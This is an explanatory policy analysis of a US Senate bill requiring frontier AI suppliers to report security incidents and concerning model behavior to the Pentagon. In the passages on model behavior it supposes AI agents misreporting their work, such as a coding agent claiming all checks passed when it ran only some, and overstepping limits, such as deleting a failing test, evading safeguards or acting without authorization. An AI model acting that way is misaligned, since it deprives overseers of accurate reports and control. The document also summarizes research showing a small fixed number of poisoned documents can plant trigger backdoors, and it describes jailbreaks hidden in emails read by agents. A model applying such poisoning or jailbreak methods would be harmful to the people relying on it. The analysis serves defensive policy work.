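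The last part of category A covers "credible evidence indicating attempts or material vulnerabilities" related to the theft of weights or to unauthorized access. Only the vulnerabilities have to be material, so an attempted theft that never had a chance of success would still be reportable if the evidence for it was credible. For vulnerabilities, this part overlaps with category E, which has a longer deadline.

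Section 1513 of the fiscal year 2026 act, which requires security standards for AI that the Department acquires, covers some of the same risks. The law firm Freshfields quotes the act as requiring the Department's framework to address "unintended exposure or theft" of AI systems or data. "Unintended exposure" usefully describes a common accident, in which someone leaves a storage folder open to the internet and nobody knows whether a stranger found it. S. 4656 does not use the term, but an open folder of weights would very likely be a material vulnerability, so category A should cover it even without proof of a download.

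### The matching words of S. 5601

According to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026), the standing file in S. 5601 would list "known or suspected material incidents." Suspicion may therefore be enough for an incident to be listed, whereas S. 4656 requires credible evidence of an attempt. But the incident must be material, which S. 4656 does not require of thefts or attempted thefts.

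Vincent describes S. 5601 slightly differently, listing "suspected material incidents" and "any unauthorized access, exfiltration, or sabotage" as separate items. The difference matters for small events. If an intruder briefly accessed a folder holding the weights of an obsolete chatbot, S. 4656 would require a report. S. 5601 would too if it covers "any" unauthorized access, but perhaps not if the event must be material.

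The two accounts also differ on which incidents the 72-hour deadline covers. Vincent's wording here closely matches the summary of S. 4656 from Gillibrand's office, so it may describe that bill instead. If the deadline covers incidents that pose an acute national security risk, as The Vanguard USA reports, the theft of a current frontier model's complete weights would surely qualify, but the brief visit to the chatbot folder would not.

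### When a company has discovered a theft

S. 4656 does not define "discovery" or "credible evidence." An invented investigation shows how much this could matter:

- On Monday, monitoring software at Larkspur flags a transfer of 300 gigabytes from a storage server to an unfamiliar address.
- On Tuesday, an analyst finds that the transfer used the account of an employee who is on vacation.
- On Thursday, the employee says that she has not logged in for a week.
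- The following Wednesday, engineers establish that the files were part of a recent checkpoint.

Credible evidence of an attempt is itself a covered incident, so Larkspur could not safely wait to start the 72 hours until the following Wednesday, when it had proof that weights had left the company. The period arguably began on Tuesday, although the employee might have been catching up on work from a hotel. By Thursday that explanation no longer fits, and it would be hard to deny that the evidence is credible. Larkspur might still object that nobody yet knew the files were weights, but that would be a weak excuse if the server held little else.

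Larkspur has little reason to delay, since the bill requires a report to include only what the company knows when it files. A company's lawyers will still worry about telling the Pentagon of a theft that turns out to be a backup job. The bill also does not settle whose awareness counts as the company's if the analyst suspects theft on Tuesday but her manager does not read the message until Friday.

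S. 4656 requires a report within 72 hours of discovery, so the duty still applies to a theft that a company uncovers two years after it happened. But if the company discovered the theft more than 72 hours before the reporting clause entered its contract, the deadline would have passed before the duty existed. The standing file in S. 5601 would handle such a theft better, because the reported requirement to list known incidents has no starting date. An old theft can still matter to the Department if the stolen model, or one that the developer built from it, remains in use.

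### Foreign adversaries and category B

Category B covers much more than weights. It applies when a foreign adversary tries to get unauthorized access to sensitive AI information, systems or intellectual property, or to "acquire, influence, or exfiltrate" them. Training methods and source code would clearly qualify, and a list of the employees who can open the weights probably would too. The category mentions insider threats, compromised personnel, covert affiliations and "other deceptive means" as methods an adversary might use.

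S. 4656 does not say who counts as a foreign adversary. Category B lists no countries and does not mention businesses, so it is unclear whether a private AI company in China that steals a rival's code for its own profit would count. The AI Cyber Defense Act, a House bill of October 22, is more precise in a related definition. According to MeriTalk, it excludes foreign businesses from its AI security program if they or their parent companies are headquartered in China, Russia, Iran, North Korea or Cuba.

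Category B also covers an "individual" who acts on a foreign adversary's behalf, but the bill defines an individual as a natural person. That leaves out the front companies that intelligence services use, such as a consulting firm set up by a foreign service to buy Larkspur's training code. The gap may not matter much in practice, because a court could treat the firm as the adversary under another name or look to the people who run it. The drafters could close the gap by writing "person," which in federal statutes normally includes companies.

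The verbs are also broad. "Unauthorized" applies to access but, on a plain reading, not to "acquire" or "influence." If a fund owned by a foreign government openly offered to buy a stake in Larkspur that included access to its technical plans, that could be an attempt to acquire sensitive information. A foreign official who publicly urged Larkspur to change its chatbot's answers about a disputed border could be trying to influence an AI system. The phrase "other deceptive means" suggests that the drafters had deception in mind, but it ends a list that begins with "including," so the methods are examples and do not clearly exclude an open approach.

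Ordinary phishing is a bigger practical problem. Phishing messages are fake emails or texts meant to trick people into giving up a password or opening harmful software. If a foreign intelligence service sends one to a Larkspur recruiter and the mail filter deletes it before she sees it, Category A probably doesn't apply, because little connects the message with the weights. Category B does apply if the sender wanted a way into Larkspur's AI systems, and on a literal reading Larkspur would have to report the deleted email within 72 hours. Category B covers failed attempts and has no test of materiality or credible evidence.

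A large AI company can expect such messages all the time, but most would go unreported because category B requires a foreign adversary and the company usually won't know who sent them. Companies that investigate more would therefore have more to report. If Larkspur pays for a threat-intelligence team that traces 400 messages in a month to a foreign service, it has up to 400 attempts to report, while a competitor that deletes the same messages without investigating has none. Identifying the culprit in a serious intrusion could also take months, so the 72-hour period under category B could begin long after the company had repaired the damage.

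The Secretary's guidance could reduce the number of trivial reports. It must include factors for deciding whether an incident is "material or reportable," which gives the Secretary some basis for excluding bulk phishing or allowing a single report per campaign. But Congress attached conditions to other categories and none to this one, so a cautious company might not rely on guidance alone. Under S. 5601, a blocked message would probably not be a material incident, and it would almost never present an acute national security risk.

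### Banks's argument about insiders

Senator Banks has made the fullest public case for treating employees as a security risk. In his letter of October 7, which IANS reported, he wrote that insider threats at frontier AI companies "are becoming a direct risk to military operations." He expects the May 2026 agreements to become more important as models improve at cyber operations and military planning, and he argues that the same improvements make the models more attractive to foreign intelligence services.

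Banks acknowledged that the leading companies already have internal security programs but argued that private industry could not deal with a threat of this size alone. He asked for an assessment of the gaps in those programs and for a staff briefing on the main risks, the Pentagon offices responsible, and the money and people those offices would need. Much of this is about helping the companies as well as overseeing them. For example, an AI company can check an applicant's references, but it usually can't find out whether a foreign service has approached the applicant's family.

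The harms in the letter would fall under different parts of S. 4656. An insider who stole weights would trigger category A whatever the motive, and one who planted a backdoor would trigger category D or E. Category B could apply to an insider who revealed how the military uses a model while working for a foreign adversary, but neither A nor B would fit an angry employee who posted the same details online.

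Banks's main example is the former Google engineer convicted in January of economic espionage. According to IANS, the engineer stole confidential information about the company's AI technology, but that description does not establish whether the stolen files included weights. If they did, category A would apply. If they contained only hardware designs or software, the theft would have to fit category B, which requires a link to a foreign adversary.

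Even the conviction might not prove that link, because economic espionage under federal law means stealing a trade secret while intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government or its agents. A thief can know that a government will benefit without acting on its behalf. The reporting deadline also comes near the start of a case, well before the verdict, when a company may know only that an employee copied files to the wrong place. Category B is therefore a poor fit for the kind of case Banks has in mind. It would be more useful if it covered any significant theft of AI secrets by an employee and left the government to investigate who was behind it.

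The case supports Banks's claim that insiders at a leading AI company can do serious damage. It is weaker evidence for a new reporting duty, because prosecutors learned of the theft without one. The Department might have learned of it sooner under such a duty, but the conviction alone doesn't show how much sooner.

### Excess permissions, leaked designs and distillation

Suppose an engineer moves from Larkspur's training team to its sales team, and nobody removes her access to the weights. If she never uses it, there has been no unauthorized access, but there may still be a material vulnerability. One forgotten permission for a trusted employee probably isn't material, while 900 probably are. If she does open the files, whether her access is unauthorized depends on whether the term covers access that the system permits but company policy forbids. S. 4656 doesn't specify this, so a company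 with vague access rules could have less to report than one with strict rules.

S. 5601 would address this problem earlier because its standing file would list who has access to the weights. A Pentagon reviewer who saw salespeople on the list could question their access before anyone misused it. Representative Jackson's amendment, in the text from the House Rules Committee, would also address such "personnel-related security risks," but only through voluntary guidance.

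A leak of a model's architecture is harder to fit into either Senate bill. The architecture is the design of the network, such as how many layers it has and how they connect. Companies often keep it secret, along with their training methods. Someone who steals the design and training methods still needs computers and data, but may be able to build the model's successors too, whereas someone who steals the weights gets one finished model. Category A does not cover designs. If an engineer took Larkspur's complete training plan to an American startup, category B would not cover it either, because no foreign adversary was involved. The Secretary could still ask for a report under category G. S. 5601 might require one if the leak was a material theft affecting the model's security, but this is unclear from the published accounts.

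Distillation, which is training a new model on the outputs of another, does not require leaked weights. A rival might send Larkspur's model two million questions through ordinary customer accounts, save the answers and train its own model to imitate them. The new model can do much of what the original does and costs far less to develop. Developers also distill their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, so distillation is not suspicious in itself.

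Category A does not cover ordinary distillation, because a rival that distills a model never accesses its weights and ends up with different ones. In principle, an attack that uses a model's answers to calculate some of its actual weights is an exception, and if successful it could be an unauthorized acquisition. Category E might also apply if the rival exploited a material weakness, because that category mentions the unauthorized "extraction" of a model.

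Whether category B covers copying a model through its answers depends mainly on who does the copying. If a foreign intelligence service opens thousands of accounts under false names to copy the model's abilities, it is using deceptive means, and Larkspur could reasonably call this an attempt to acquire its intellectual property. The service could reply that it paid for the answers like any other customer. Breaking Larkspur's terms of use does not by itself make the answers stolen property. If an American competitor did the same thing, category B would not apply, even though Larkspur would lose just as much.

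According to MeriTalk, the AI Cyber Defense Act would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) work with industry to define "AI distillation attacks" and write voluntary standards for detecting and preventing them. NIST would have to begin talks with companies within 180 days of enactment, but the bill sets no deadline for finishing the standards. S. 4656 would require its reporting clause in new contracts after 30 days. Larkspur could therefore have to decide whether two million suspicious questions were a covered incident well before the government had defined a distillation attack.

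## Supply-chain compromise, poisoned data and checkpoints, and discovered vulnerabilities

An attacker can also harm a model by changing what goes into it, without stealing anything. Category C of S. 4656 covers compromises of the suppliers and tools a developer depends on, and category D covers tampering with a model's data and files. A company would have 72 hours to report either. Category E covers weaknesses that someone could exploit, which a company would have seven days to report.

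### From raw data to a military system

Larkspur, the invented developer, starts a new model by collecting text from the public web and buying specialist examples from a data company. An intruder who breaks into the data company compromises part of Larkspur's supply chain, so category C applies. If the intruder also changes the examples, category D applies as well.

Larkspur trains the model on rented computers, using dozens of free software libraries (packages of ready-made code) written by people it doesn't know. Category C expressly includes software, hardware and cloud supply chains, and category D includes the checkpoints that training produces. Category D also covers tampering with the "evaluation pipelines" that Larkspur then uses to test the model, because an attacker who has planted a backdoor may want to change the tests so that the model passes.

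Larkspur delivers the model with a system prompt, filters that block dangerous requests and software that monitors use. The Department may also connect a collection of its own documents for the model to search. Category D lists all of these and the mechanism for sending updates. That mechanism is an attractive target because one false update could replace a sound model on every machine that accepts it.

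Category E can apply at any stage, even without an attacker. If an engineer finds that anyone at Larkspur can overwrite a checkpoint, she has discovered a failure of access controls, even if nobody has ever overwritten one.

Categories C and D often overlap, as when a tampered library rewrites a checkpoint. Both have the same deadline. Category C applies only if the compromise could affect what the Department receives, so an event that falls outside C may still be reportable under D, which has no such limit.

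### What "could reasonably affect" means

Under the U.S. Senate text, a compromise falls within category C if it "could reasonably affect" the confidentiality, integrity, availability, reliability or security of the Department's model or system. Confidentiality means that outsiders can't see what should be secret, integrity means that nobody has improperly changed the model or system, and availability means that it works when people need it.

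The word "could" means that Larkspur doesn't have to find an actual effect, and "reasonably" excludes far-fetched chains of events. The answer will depend mostly on what the compromised part was connected to. Malicious software probably could affect the Department's model if it were on a computer that assembles each new release, but probably not if it were on one used to design advertisements.

S. 4656 does not define "compromise," although clause 252.204-7012 does, so it is unclear whether the term covers a flood that shuts down Larkspur's cloud provider. The flood would make the model unavailable, but nobody would have compromised anything in the usual security sense. The bill also doesn't specify whether to judge the possible effect by what the company knew at the time or by what it learned later. The first reading makes more sense, because the second would let a company delay its report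 in the hope that a month of investigation would show none was needed.

### A tampered library at a subcontractor

Larkspur hires Tern Data, an invented firm of 30 people, to clean up the aircraft maintenance records for a fine-tuned military model. Tern uses a free software library to extract text from scanned pages. On Monday, an attacker publishes a malicious new version of the library, and one of Tern's computers installs it automatically. The malicious version works normally but also copies every password and access key it finds. On Wednesday, Tern sees a public warning, finds the malicious version and calls Larkspur.

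Someone has clearly compromised software that Tern used to prepare data for fine-tuning. Whether category C applies depends on what the stolen keys open:

- If they open only Tern's invoicing software, the theft could not reasonably affect the model.
- If they allow the thief to read the finished records, the thief could learn what Larkspur is teaching the model. That is a threat to confidentiality, though Larkspur could argue that the records are not the model.
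- If they allow the thief to change the records, category C applies even before anyone finds a changed record.

Larkspur can check for changes with hashes, short codes that a computer calculates from a file's contents. Changing even one character of a record changes its hash. If Larkspur kept the original hashes somewhere the attacker couldn't reach, it can check 80,000 records in minutes. If every record matches, Larkspur can say so in the report, but it still has a duty to file one. If 60 records don't match and nobody authorized the changes, category D applies too.

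Tern would not have to report to the Department under S. 4656, because it neither develops nor provides a frontier model. Larkspur knows about the compromise only because Tern called. Clause 252.204-7012 would work better if the records were covered defense information, because Tern would then have to report directly to the Department.

A list of the software and data behind its model would also help Larkspur quickly see where else it had used the library. Representative Janelle Bynum, an Oregon Democrat, offered an amendment on such a list, an "artificial intelligence functional bill of materials." The House Rules Committee text would implement it by adding a contracting restriction to the DFARS.

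### LiteLLM, Mercor and OpenAI

The Tern example closely resembles a real attack on LiteLLM, a free library that connects applications to AI services from many companies. On March 24, 2026, an attacker published two malicious versions of the library on PyPI, the main public download site for Python code. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), these versions searched for passwords, cloud credentials and access keys and sent them to the attacker. The maintainers believe the attack began with Trivy, a security scanner they used to check their own releases.

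Some victims had never chosen to install LiteLLM, because other packages install it automatically. The false versions were available only briefly. LiteLLM says they were up for about 40 minutes, while NHS Digital's *LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromise* (2026) gives times almost three hours apart.

One of the victims was Mercor, which recruits experts to produce training data for customers including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Mercor said it was one of thousands of companies affected. *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (Nolan, 2026) reports that an extortion gang called Lapsus$ claimed to have taken up to four terabytes of its data. There were also unconfirmed reports that the breach had exposed customers' datasets and details of their secret projects. Meta suspended its work with Mercor, and OpenAI and Anthropic began investigations, according to The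 Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026).

S. 4656 would not have required Mercor to report, because it sells data rather than models. OpenAI, however, already had its 2025 award from the Department. If the bill had been law and the Secretary had designated an OpenAI model, OpenAI would have had to find out whether Mercor's data went into that model and whether the intruders could change the data or only copy it. Mercor answered neither question in its public statement, which Smalley also reports in *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack*. While a supplier is still investigating, its customer will find it hard to be sure that the breach could not reasonably affect its model. That favors reporting early, even if the model turns out to be unaffected.

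In May, a supply-chain attack reached two OpenAI employees' devices. The attacker had tampered with 84 versions of TanStack, a set of free libraries for building web applications. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI confirms security breach in TanStack supply chain attack*, the malicious code took a limited amount of credential material from internal code repositories. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) reports no evidence that anyone altered the company's software or compromised its production systems. OpenAI still began replacing the certificates that prove its Mac applications are genuine.

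The two devices had not yet received stricter settings that would have blocked the download, according to SecurityWeek. OpenAI was introducing those settings because a March attack through a different library had affected its signing materials.

Category C depends on what a compromise could do, so OpenAI might have to report even without evidence that anyone altered its software. It would have to report if the stolen credentials allowed someone to change code that OpenAI uses to train or run the Department's model, but not if they opened only a repository for an unrelated web page. A company may not know within 72 hours what the credentials allowed, so cautious suppliers would probably report many attacks that turn out to have had no effect on the Department. Some of those reports would still be useful. If four suppliers named the same library in one week, the Department could check its own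 computers for it.

### How poisoning works

Poisoning a model's data means adding or changing material so that the model behaves in a way its developer did not intend. The change may make the model worse or create a backdoor that works only when a particular trigger appears, such as an unusual phrase. Ordinary testing can easily miss a backdoor because the model behaves normally without the trigger.

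The parts of a model that category D lists offer an attacker different opportunities:

- **Training data** is easy to reach, because developers collect much of it from the public web. But the attacker can't be sure that a developer will use a particular page.
- **Fine-tuning data** usually comes in smaller amounts and from fewer people, often outside contractors. An attacker may need to get inside one of them.
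- **A retrieval collection** gives the quickest results. A false document can mislead the model as soon as the system finds it, but removing the document ends the problem.
- **A checkpoint** is harder to reach, because an attacker needs access to the company's storage, but one change can affect several later models.

Earlier research on poisoned training data generally assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed percentage of it. Under that assumption, larger models are harder to poison because they train on more text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether the number of poisoned documents matters more than their percentage. The researchers came from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities.

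The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then random gibberish. The attack succeeded if a model produced gibberish after the trigger but wrote normally without it.

At every model size, 250 poisoned documents were enough for the attack to work, but 100 were not. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, yet the attack worked about equally well on both. For a model with 13 billion weights, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training text. By comparison, Souly and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that an attacker could manipulate enough of Wikipedia to affect about 0.27 percent of one widely used training dataset.

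The team found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on examples that taught it to answer harmful requests when a trigger appeared and to refuse them otherwise. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference to the attack. The poisoned models also scored about as well as clean ones on standard capability tests, so a developer checking only those scores would not have detected the poisoning.

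Souly and colleagues did not show that someone could put a working backdoor into a finished military model. Frontier models have far more than 13 billion weights, and gibberish is easy to teach. A backdoor that makes an agent leak files in one situation might need many more examples. They also did not test whether backdoors from early training survive the later training that makes a model helpful and safe. In a smaller experiment, they taught a model to switch from English to German after a trigger, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect.

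The study is still a good reason not to judge how serious poisoning is by the share of data affected. A reporting threshold of 0.1% of the training text would have excluded every successful attack on the models trained from scratch.

### Finding a backdoor

A tester who doesn't know the trigger has to search for it among a practically endless number of prompts. Developers can also filter out suspicious documents before training, but filtering alone can't rule out a backdoor. Souly and colleagues cite a 2025 method that teaches a model a secret response without that response appearing in the training data. They also cite a 2024 competition in which teams searched for hidden triggers in safety-trained models, and they call for more work on detection.

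Defenders have one advantage, because the attacker has to choose the poisoned documents first and the developer can then examine both the data and the finished model. But S. 4656 does not require a company to check for poisoning, so a developer could supply a poisoned model for years without discovering the problem and have nothing to report.

If a tester at Larkspur finds a backdoor but doesn't know how it got there, category E applies and the company has seven days to report it. If she traces it to an altered checkpoint, category D also applies, with its shorter deadline. Companies will probably discover tampering more often from access logs and hashes than from a model's answers.

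### Small and accidental changes

Category D has no materiality test. If a faulty script at Larkspur garbles 12 pages of a 400,000-page retrieval collection, and an engineer restores them from a backup the next morning, the company may still have to report the damage within 72 hours. The category includes "corruption," which in ordinary computing covers accidental damage.

Larkspur could argue that "corruption" should cover only deliberate acts because neighboring words, such as "poisoning" and "manipulation," refer to deliberate acts. Courts often interpret a word in a list this way. But that reading would make "corruption" nearly redundant. The drafters also limited the categories around category D. Category C requires a possible effect on the Department's model or system, while E and F use "material" or "materially." A court could conclude that the drafters deliberately left category D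 without a limit.

The broad wording also creates a problem with web data. Larkspur may collect thousands of pages that advertisers or propagandists wrote to influence AI models. If its filters remove them before training, it could reasonably say that nobody poisoned its training data. But if Larkspur knows that a few hundred got through, Category D, as worded, covers them, even if the dataset is for a research model that the Department will never see.

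The Secretary's guidance could help by giving examples of changes too minor to report. Changing the bill would be more reliable, and the drafters could copy the "could reasonably affect" test from category C. That test would be better than a minimum number of documents, because a small change can be dangerous. If one of the 12 garbled pages gave the wrong torque for a bolt, and a mechanic used it that night, the Department would need to know.

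The same test would bring categories C and D together where it is hard to tell the supply chain from the data. MemOS, for example, stores memories for AI models to use in later conversations. According to SC Media's *MemTensor npm, PyPI packages compromised with cross-platform credential stealer*, attackers published malicious versions of it, including one that exposed prompts to them and ran whenever a user's prompt called up a memory. That is a supply-chain compromise, and it would fall under category D only if the attackers also changed the memories or something else on that category's list.

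### When a jailbreak is a material vulnerability

Category E applies when a company discovers a "material vulnerability" or a similar problem, such as a backdoor, that "could permit" someone to misuse, degrade or extract a model, or to change it without permission. A jailbreak is a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards, for example by presenting a forbidden request as part of a story. Almost any jailbreak could permit some misuse, so whether one falls under Category E has to depend on whether it is "material."

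S. 4656 does not mention jailbreaks. AGORA's copy of section 1512 of the fiscal year 2026 defense act lists them as a security threat separate from model tampering and supply chain attacks, but doesn't specify when a jailbreak is serious. According to *New AI Incident Reporting Framework Proposed for DOD*, the House draft for 2027 would count a weakness if it could materially affect mission performance, among other grounds.

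A prompt that reliably gets detailed help with making a nerve agent from Larkspur's public chatbot is clearly material, while one that only makes it swear is clearly not. Jailbreaks that work once in 50 attempts, or that produce only information anyone could find in a library, are harder to judge. A sensible judgment would depend on how much harm the answers could do, how often the prompt works, how much skill it requires, and whether another safeguard would catch the result.

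The severity of a jailbreak also depends on how the model is used. A jailbreak that is harmless in a chatbot could be a material vulnerability in an agent that reads outside documents and can send files. Even on a classified network, where only people with clearance can type prompts, such an agent takes in text from strangers. If it reads an email in which an attacker has hidden a jailbreak, the attacker may gain some control over it without ever logging in.

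Developers routinely look for jailbreaks. If Larkspur's testers find 300 in a month, most will probably be variations on a few weaknesses, and the Department would learn more from one report on each weakness than from 300 reports. Category F excludes behavior that a company has already disclosed, but category E has no matching exception. The Secretary's guidance could address this by allowing companies to report a new variation as an update to an earlier report unless it makes the problem much worse.

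### A weakness, an attempt and a compromise

LiteLLM was attacked a second time in October, through a weakness its maintainers had known about for months. In May, they had accidentally published a file containing the master key to an internal tool. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that they noticed and removed the file but did not cancel the key. The attacker used the key to gain control of the project's code repositories.

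On October 21, the attacker released another false version. The attacker used one engineer's account to change the release process, a second to approve the release and a third to delete the records, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026). Martin cites an estimate of about 49,000 downloads. Within about four and a half hours of the release, the attacker was testing which AI models stolen Amazon cloud credentials gave access to.

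If Larkspur had made the same mistake with a key to its own code, the exposure in May would very likely have been a material failure of access controls under category E. The report would have had to list the steps Larkspur had taken to fix the failure. Someone writing that list, or reading it at the Department, might have noticed that the key still worked. By October, the only possible report would have been about a compromise.

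S. 4656 treats unused weaknesses, failed attempts and completed acts differently depending on the target:

| Target | Unused weakness | Failed attempt | Completed act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | A, if material | A, with credible evidence | A |
| Supply chain | E, if material | No general duty | C, if it could reasonably affect what the Department receives |
| Data, checkpoints, prompts and filters | E, if material | No general duty | D, however small |

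The gap is in the middle column. If an angry engineer tries to replace a checkpoint of the military's model with a poisoned one and the access controls stop her, category D does not apply because she has altered nothing. Category B would apply if she was working for a foreign adversary, and category E if her attempt revealed a material weakness. Otherwise, Larkspur has no clear duty to report the attempt, although it may have to report a blocked phishing email from a foreign intelligence service. In a letter reported by IANS, Senator Banks warned of insiders planting backdoors. The bill would address that concern better if category D, like category A, included attempts supported by credible evidence.

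### Supply-chain compromise and the Anthropic designation

The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk is different from a supply-chain compromise under category C. A compromise means that someone has interfered with a supplier or tool, whereas a designation requires no incident, only the government's judgment that a supplier or product could be used against it. Anthropic's ordinary control over its own model was enough for the appeals court, but such control is not a compromise.

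In an attack on October 29, someone published a tampered copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension, which lets programmers use Claude inside their code editors, on a marketplace that the Eclipse Foundation runs. The copy was designed to let the attacker log in to a programmer's computer. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* (2026), the maker of the Cursor editor estimated that the copy had affected at most 5,000 of its users and had no evidence of a problem with Anthropic's official distribution.

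If a Larkspur programmer had installed that copy on a computer she used to build the Department's model, category C would probably have applied. The duty would not have depended on which company's product the extension imitated or on Anthropic's designation.

A supplier may still worry that reporting a compromise will lead to its being designated a supply chain risk. The Department's instructions for clause 252.204-7012 forbid contracting officers from holding a report by itself against a contractor, but the reporting section of S. 4656 has no similar protection. If Larkspur honestly reported a tampered library, the Secretary could use that report to help justify designating Larkspur itself. Larkspur's lawyers would therefore have a reason to read "could reasonably affect" as narrowly as they can.

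## Materially concerning model behavior

Category F of S. 4656 would require a company to report "materially concerning model behavior" even if nobody had stolen the model, tampered with it or found a weakness in its security. The heading of the bill's reporting section separates "security incidents" from "concerning model behaviors," and a summary from Senator Gillibrand's office does the same. According to Defense One (2026), the summary gives companies three days to report security breaches and seven to report concerning behavior. The bill calls both "covered incidents," although the term does not fit some of the behavior in category F well.

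### Abilities and acts

The U.S. Senate text gives a list of examples. Four of them describe what a model can do:

- materially increased capability for cyber offense and, apparently, for exploitation, which usually means using a weakness in software to break into it;
- capabilities related to chemical or biological weapons;
- automated research and development in national security fields;
- automated research and development toward "increasingly powerful artificial systems," which presumably means AI that helps to build better AI.

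Three more describe what a model does: exploiting or evading safeguards, behaving deceptively, and acting on its own without authorization. The list ends with any other behavior that poses a significant risk to national security or to the Department's operations, personnel or systems.

A developer usually discovers an ability by giving the model a set of tasks and counting how many it completes. Finding one this way doesn't mean anything has gone wrong, and the ability may be what the customer wants. If the Department pays Larkspur, the invented developer, for a model that finds weaknesses in military networks, improving the model at that work will probably also make it better at attacking networks.

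A short reporting deadline clearly makes sense for an unauthorized act, because someone can investigate it, stop it and perhaps reverse it. A higher test score is less urgent, unless the model is already in use or close to release. Section 1501 of the House text mostly avoids mixing the two, because a higher score would not by itself meet the definition of an incident that *New AI Incident Reporting Framework Proposed for DOD* describes.

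The two research examples could refer to an ability or an activity. Suppose Larkspur uses its own model to write training code and run experiments overnight. If category F covers the activity, Larkspur would have to tell the Department about its ordinary engineering methods. If it covers only the ability, Larkspur would need a test for when a model is doing the research itself rather than helping researchers, and the bill does not include one.

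"Deceptive behavior" also needs limits. Models often make false statements, mostly by mistake. A tester has better evidence of deception if the model had the right information and gave a different account. For example, a coding agent may report that all 40 checks passed when its own log shows that it ran only 25. But a model that plays a liar in a negotiation exercise at the user's request isn't deceiving anyone. Researchers also sometimes train a model to deceive in order to study how to detect deception. S. 4656 would apply to every model Larkspur develops, so Larkspur would have to rely on the word "materially" to exclude such a research model.

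Whether an action is unauthorized depends on whose authorization counts. A user may ask an agent to do something that the developer's rules forbid, or the Department may permit something that the developer doesn't. An agent with permission to edit every file in a project might delete the one test its code keeps failing. Its permissions allow the deletion, but the engineer who granted them would never have agreed to it.

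It is also unclear which examples the phrase "materially increased capability for" applies to. If it applies to "deceptive behavior," Larkspur would have to report a model that had become materially better at deceiving people, but that example would not cover a model that used an existing skill to deceive someone for the first time. The drafters could prevent this reading by listing capabilities and behaviors separately.

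### Which examples must pose a significant risk

The words "significant risk" come at the end of the list and may limit only the last example, since courts often attach a phrase in that position to the nearest item alone. On this reading, Larkspur would have to report deceptive behavior even if it posed no significant risk. But the word "other" supports the opposite reading, because "other behavior that poses a significant risk" implies that the earlier examples pose one too.

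If the agent that skipped 15 checks was working on a shoe retailer's website, the false report poses no risk to national security, and Larkspur has to report the incident only under the first reading. If the agent was working on software that schedules aircraft repairs for the military, Larkspur could have to report the incident under either reading.

The opening words, "materially concerning," may still exclude the retailer's case, but that depends on whether "including" introduces examples that always count or examples that count only when they are serious enough. A company that wanted to report less would choose the second meaning, though a cautious one would hesitate to rely on it.

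Another part of the bill sets a more practical limit. The seven-day deadline applies to behavior that the Secretary's guidance specifies, or that "a reasonable person would deem likely to be material." Few reasonable people would consider the retailer's case material to the Department. But this limit affects only the deadline, and the contract clause would still require a report of "any covered incident." In theory, a behavior could be reportable with no deadline. Moving the words "significant risk" to the start of category F would settle the matter.

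### The baseline for "materially increased"

S. 4656 does not specify a baseline for deciding whether a model's capability for cyber offense has increased. Suppose Larkspur gives four models the same 100 hacking tasks in a closed environment. The model the Department uses completes 40, Larkspur's latest public model completes 52, and its new, unreleased model completes 61. A rival's model, already on sale, completes 65.

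The new model is 21 points better than the Department's, 9 better than the public one and 4 worse than the rival's. Because the rival's model is better, Larkspur could argue that it has added nothing to what an attacker can already buy. Comparing the new model with the rival's helps in judging the danger to the country as a whole, but the Department also needs to know what accepting an upgrade would change on its own networks.

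Comparing each version with the previous one can miss gradual change. If Larkspur releases a new version each month and each gains 4 points, each gain may look immaterial, but after five months the model will have gained 20 points without a report.

Some measured gains are also due to chance. If each model had been tested on its own random sample of 100 tasks, two equally good models would differ by nine percentage points or more about one time in five. Giving both models the same tasks makes the comparison more precise, and so does repeating each task several times. A company that must report within seven days may not have finished the repeats.

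A model can also improve without any change to its weights. With better software tools or more time for each task, the public model might complete 61 tasks instead of 52. An attacker could use the same tools, so the Department has reason to want the higher figure. A test can also become too easy to measure further improvement. Once a model completes 98 of the 100 tasks, its score can hardly rise, and a developer that never replaces the test will have little to report.

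The Secretary could settle most of this in the guidance the bill requires. A sensible baseline would be the last version for which the company gave the Department results, because small gains would then add up until they required a report. The bill would also require the Secretary to update the guidance as AI capabilities change, so the tests could change too.

### What counts as already disclosed

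Category F excludes behavior "previously disclosed to the Department." This could save both sides a lot of paperwork, because developers often release a model with a system card, a document describing the model's tests and known problems. Larkspur could argue that publishing the card on its website counts as disclosure, since anyone at the Department could read it there. The Department could reply that publishing something publicly is not the same as disclosing it to a particular customer. Larkspur can avoid the argument by emailing the card to the office that receives incident reports.

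A card would still leave gaps:

- **Timing.** A card normally appears at release, but testers may discover a behavior months earlier. The seven days would run out long before publication, and a model that the company never releases may have no card at all.
- **Detail.** A card may mention that a model "sometimes exceeds its instructions." It is debatable whether this discloses that the model disables a particular security log. A company may also have good reason to leave such details out of a public document, since they could help an attacker.
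- **Frequency.** A card may report a behavior in 1 percent of test runs. If a later version shows it in 20 percent, the behavior is the same but the risk is not. The bill refers to "such behavior" and does not mention its frequency.

The exemption also leaves open who must have made the disclosure. If Larkspur finds that a model the Department uses for crisis planning leans toward escalation, it has probably found a significant risk to military operations. But the Department may already know of the research Vincent mentions on that tendency. Larkspur could then claim that outside researchers had disclosed the behavior, even if they never tested Larkspur's model. A better rule would exempt a finding only if the same behavior, with a similar frequency and effect, had already been disclosed in the same model or a closely related one.

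### S. 5601 and the Senate's defense bill

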